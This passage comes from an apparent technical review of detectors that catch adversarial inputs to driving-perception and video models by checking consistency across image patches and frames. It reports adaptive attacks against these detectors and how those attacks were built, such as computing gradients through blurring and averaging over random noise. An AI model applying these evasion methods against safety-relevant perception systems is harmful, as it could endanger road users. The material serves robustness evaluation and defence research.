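A later method uses the same two-way KL divergence as AdvIT, but compares what an object looks like with how it moves. When the two disagree too much, the system replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one, so the car still has a label it can use, which a plain detector would not provide. According to *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), this gave the right label in 92.1% of cases on the nuScenes driving dataset and took 19 milliseconds.

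Consistency over time can also help reveal attacks on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) deals with cars that share lidar data. On clean data, the overlap between the sets of objects detected in successive frames was around 0.8. Under three standard attacks, it usually fell below 0.3.

All these checks need labels or boxes to compare, but some newer driving systems go straight from sensor data to steering and braking. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, therefore trained a neural network to detect inconsistencies in the images themselves. It combines the spatial and temporal ideas by comparing images from three cameras with overlapping views and from two successive frames. They trained it on blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects, the same three kinds of attack it has to recognise. The patch check and AdvIT have the advantage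 of needing no examples of an attack.

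## Did the detectors hold up against attackers who knew how they worked?

When Xiao and colleagues attacked their own detectors with full knowledge of how they worked, both still caught nearly all the attacks. Another team designed an attack against AdvIT that made its detection little better than chance, although only for video classification. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed to defeat the patch check.

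### Adaptive attacks on blurring and on patches

Xiao and colleagues attacked the patch check and the competing blur method under the same limits. They capped the perturbation at an L2 distance of 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, because they considered anything larger too visible. They computed this distance as a root mean square over all pixel values, so 0.06 corresponds to about 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

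Blurring is a fixed operation, so attackers could treat it as one more layer of the network and compute gradients through it. On BDD100K, this attack cut the blur method's AUC to as low as 0%. That is far worse than guessing, since the method rated nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than nearly every clean one.

To get past the patch check, the attacker tries to produce the false map on both the whole image and K random patches. If every patch produced its part of the false map, the results would match wherever patches overlap, and the image would pass. The attacker picks new random patches at every step and runs for about 300 steps, three times the average for the oblivious attack.

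The table gives the AUC on BDD100K under adaptive attack. K is the number of patch pairs that the defender compares.

| Model | Attack and target | Blur (standard deviation 3) | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | DAG, street without cars | 31% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| DRN | DAG, Hello Kitty | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DRN | Houdini, street without cars | 1% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
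| DRN | Houdini, Hello Kitty | 48% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | DAG, street without cars | 66% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| DLA | DAG, Hello Kitty | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | Houdini, street without cars | 11% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| DLA | Houdini, Hello Kitty | 26% | 95% | 96% | 93% |

With five or more pairs of fixed-size patches, the AUC stayed between 93% and 100%. The attack weakened detection somewhat with a single pair, where the AUC for the street without cars on DRN was 89%, compared with 98% to 99% under oblivious attack. In the last row, the AUC with fifty pairs was 99% before the attacker adapted.

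Xiao and colleagues also let the attacker and the defender use different numbers of patches, and concluded that fifty pairs were enough to catch these attacks. For BDD100K, their appendix gives a "100% detection rate with false positive rate 95%". The false positive rate is almost certainly a slip, because it would mean flagging 95% of clean images, while their threshold for these tests let at least 95% of them pass.

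### How much does randomness protect the patch check?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the patch check survives because the attacker has too many possible patches to deal with. For 512-pixel patches in a 2048 by 1024 Cityscapes photograph, their selection algorithm allows 1,471 horizontal and 447 vertical positions for the first patch, and 31 shifts in each direction for the second:

1,471 × 447 × 31 × 31 = 631,893,057,

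or about 630 million pairs.

This number overstates the attacker's problem. If every patch gives its part of the false map, all pairs agree, so the attacker only has to handle individual patches. There are fewer than 800,000 of these, and most are nearly copies of each other. Two patches one pixel apart share 99.8% of their area. With 192 evenly spaced patches, every possible patch would share at least 88% of its area with one of them. An attacker who draws 50 patches at each of 300 steps draws 15,000 in total.

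Still, similar patches do not always get similar labels. The patch check relies on this, since an oblivious attack produces different labels even in two patches that mostly overlap. In the adaptive tests, labels in the overlapping regions usually still differed after 200 steps. The effective variety is far below 630 million, but nobody has measured it.

The main obstacle for the attacker may be that one small perturbation has to produce the right labels in many different contexts at once, rather than that the patches are chosen randomly. This could be hard even if the attacker knew exactly which patches the defender would use. Xiao and colleagues do not report a test with fixed, known patches, which would separate the two explanations.

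### The adaptive attack on AdvIT

For AdvIT, Xiao and colleagues designed an attack on the current frame and its pseudo frames together. The attacker looks for a perturbation E that minimises

l(g(Xₜ + E), Y) + (1/30) Σ l(g(pseudo frame), Y),

where g is the model, Y is the false output and l measures the distance from it. The printed formula omits g from the second part, evidently by mistake. The sum covers the k previous frames and 30 random draws of the noise that AdvIT adds to the optical flow. Averaging over draws is a standard way to attack a randomised defence, called expectation over transformation. It steers the attacker towards a perturbation that works for typical noise instead of one lucky draw.

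In the AdvIT abstract, Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate "stays almost the same" under this attack as under oblivious attacks, where it was above 95%. They also found that a perturbation made for one flow estimator is hard to transfer to another. A defender could therefore gain some protection by keeping the choice of estimator secret.

However, the formula gives the attacker little control over the pseudo frame. E changes only the current frame, so it can affect the pseudo frame only by causing the flow estimator to misplace the old pixels. Rearranging clean pixels until the model predicts a chosen false scene is probably much harder than changing their colours. An attacker who controls the whole video could also alter the earlier frames, but the formula does not adjust the frames together. The detection rate may be high partly because of this restriction.

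### A related audio detector that failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. They got around all thirteen, even though the developers had tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks.

One was a consistency check for speech recognition by Yang, Li, Chen and Song. Bo Li and Dawn Song also worked on both vision detectors. The audio detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares that transcript with the start of the full one. If an attacker has altered the recording, the two tend to differ. Yang and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks and concluded that the detector withstood them.

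Tramèr and colleagues got the system to produce the false transcript they had chosen and fooled the detector every time, even when the detector picked the length of the first part at random. The detector only slightly raised the median distortion an attack needed, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

They suspected an error in the original tests because those attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. An unlimited attacker should always succeed, if only by drowning out the recording. They also thought the problem might be that the original attack gave equal weight to the full and partial transcripts, but their own attack did the same and worked. They could not determine what had gone wrong because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

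Tramèr and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does little better than an oblivious one. They saw this in a defence that mixes each image with random other images before classifying it. Its developers had reported 63.4% accuracy under oblivious attack and about 57% under adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. They concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

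The measured accuracy of a defence also depends on how the attack is tuned. One defence, which combined several classifiers, had 48% accuracy under its developers' own evaluation code. Tripling the attack's step size cut that to 26%, and taking more steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a second method eventually brought it to 0%.

Neither the patch check nor AdvIT was among the thirteen, so none of this shows that either is broken. Forcing segmentation maps with hundreds of thousands of labels to agree may also be harder than forcing two short pieces of text to agree.

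### Possible weaknesses in the patch check's tests

Nobody appears to have applied these lessons to the patch check. Its published figures and algorithms suggest some weaknesses in the testing, but these are inferences, not results of a new attack.

Some adaptive attacks were easier to detect than oblivious ones. With random patch sizes and one pair of patches, Xiao and colleagues report an AUC of 91% for the oblivious DAG attack with a single-label map on DRN and Cityscapes, but 97% for the adaptive version. On Cityscapes, the adaptive attack was easier to detect in seven of the eight combinations of model, attack and target. With five or more pairs, both kinds of attack gave AUCs of 99% or 100%, too close to show a difference. The DRN figures may be wrong, because the appendix gives identical ones for BDD100K and one set is probably a copying error. The DLA figures for Cityscapes, which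 the appendix does not repeat, show the same pattern.

The algorithms may explain part of this. As printed, the adaptive DAG attack cuts its patches from the clean image, whereas the Houdini version cuts them from the perturbed one. If the DAG code also cut them from the clean image, the attacker would have been optimising the patches for the original image instead of the perturbed one. The difference could just be a misprint.

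Both attacks also weight the whole image and each patch equally. With fifty patches, 50 of the 51 terms come from patches, and Xiao and colleagues do not report trying other weights. The audio case shows that an attack can work with equal weights, but also that a small difference in implementation can determine whether it does.

All the reported tests kept the distortion limit at 0.06. Without tests at larger distortions, it is hard to tell whether the patch check is robust or the attack was poor at finding a solution. Measuring how detection falls as the limit rises would help distinguish the two.

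The attacker's goal was also unusually demanding, since every attack aimed to produce an entire false map. Nakka and Salzmann tested local attacks, which evaded the check without taking it into account. In one case, where 5% of the pixels had wrong labels, the check's AUC was 54%.

There are still good reasons to take the original tests seriously. The attacker drew fresh patches at every step, so the perturbation could not fit a fixed set. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of patches that the attacker and the detector each used, and included a natural-looking street as a target. Their adaptive attack on blurring was highly effective under the same distortion limit, so they could clearly build a strong one. This contrast is the best evidence that patches are harder to evade than blurring, at least for attacks that replace the whole map.

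### Attacks on AdvIT by other teams

No other team appears to have repeated the adaptive tests of either detector. But StyleFool, one of the attacks that AdvIT mostly missed in the retest by Song, Cong and colleagues, was a direct challenge to it from the start. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, designed the attack to keep the altered clip consistent over time and named AdvIT as a defence that this should bypass. (This Xiao is Xi Xiao of Tsinghua University, not Chaowei Xiao.)

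AdvIT was tested on 50 attacked videos from UCF-101 and 50 from HMDB-51, with C3D and I3D as the classifiers. AdvIT's AUC was between 92% and 99% for three earlier attacks, which independently supports the original results against oblivious attacks. For StyleFool, it was between 52% and 58%. StyleFool needs only the classifier's top label and the confidence in that label, not the classifier's parameters.

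StyleFool makes much larger changes to videos than AdvIT's developers allowed attackers to make. Cao and colleagues argue that people still don't notice them. In a survey of 160 people, only 32% correctly told the altered videos from the originals. Comparing StyleFool with the earlier attacks doesn't isolate the effect of consistency over time, because StyleFool's changes also differ in size and kind. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about segmentation, where AdvIT can compare many labels per frame instead of one label per clip.

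A smaller test used an attack that was not designed to evade AdvIT. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) describes an attack that concentrates on the most important frames and regions of a video, repeatedly querying the classifier to find what works. Against the C3D classifier on the HMDB-51 dataset, it succeeded on 92% of videos with no defence and 70% when AdvIT screened the inputs. Adversarial training reduced the rate to 60%.

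Newer attacks such as *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) could cause similar problems. FeatureFool adds the same pattern to every frame of a video, and it fooled C3D and I3D 70% to 74% of the time without querying either model. Where the background stands still, warping an earlier frame would leave the pattern in place, so AdvIT might get the same false output twice. Tang and colleagues report that the attack withstood two video defences, neither of which was AdvIT.

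By contrast, *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) describes perturbations that make neighbouring frames look less alike to a model, which should, if anything, make them easier for AdvIT to detect. Attacks on video models have also become stronger. The method in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) outperformed six earlier ones on 11 of 13 video tasks.

### Attacks on the flow estimator

An attacker can also target FlowNet, the network that AdvIT uses to estimate motion. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Attacking Optical Flow* that a printed pattern placed in a real scene can disrupt such networks. Classical methods, which estimate motion without a trained network, resisted the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* reports that the same pattern worked on every vulnerable type of network. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues found that attacks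 transferred poorly between estimators, but their attacker had a harder task.

Disrupting the optical flow would not by itself get an attack past AdvIT, because it makes the two outputs disagree more. An attacker could disrupt the flow to cause false alarms, but evading detection requires precise control over the errors. Koren, Talker and colleagues (2022) came closer to such control in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, where they corrupted the flow of a chosen object, such as a car, while keeping the rest of the flow consistent. They attacked only flow estimates and did not have to fool a second model.

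Protecting the estimator is difficult too. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tested two defences that find and remove adversarial patches before a network estimates the flow. Both made the estimates worse on clean scenes and made every flow method except FlowNetC less robust to patch attacks. A classical flow method might be a safer choice for AdvIT.

### A recent test of reconstruction-based detectors

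Some detectors of AI-generated images rebuild an image with a generative model and measure how far the copy differs from the original, much as AdvIT compares a frame with a rebuilt one. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 reduced the detectors' accuracy to nearly 0%. When the attackers knew neither the method nor its training data, accuracy still fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

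Jiang and colleagues blame the weak signal, since the differences between an image and its copy are so slight that a small perturbation overwhelms them. AdvIT compares the model's outputs instead of pixels, and an attack that replaces a whole segmentation map makes those outputs differ greatly. When the model gives only a single label for a whole clip, AdvIT has much less to compare.
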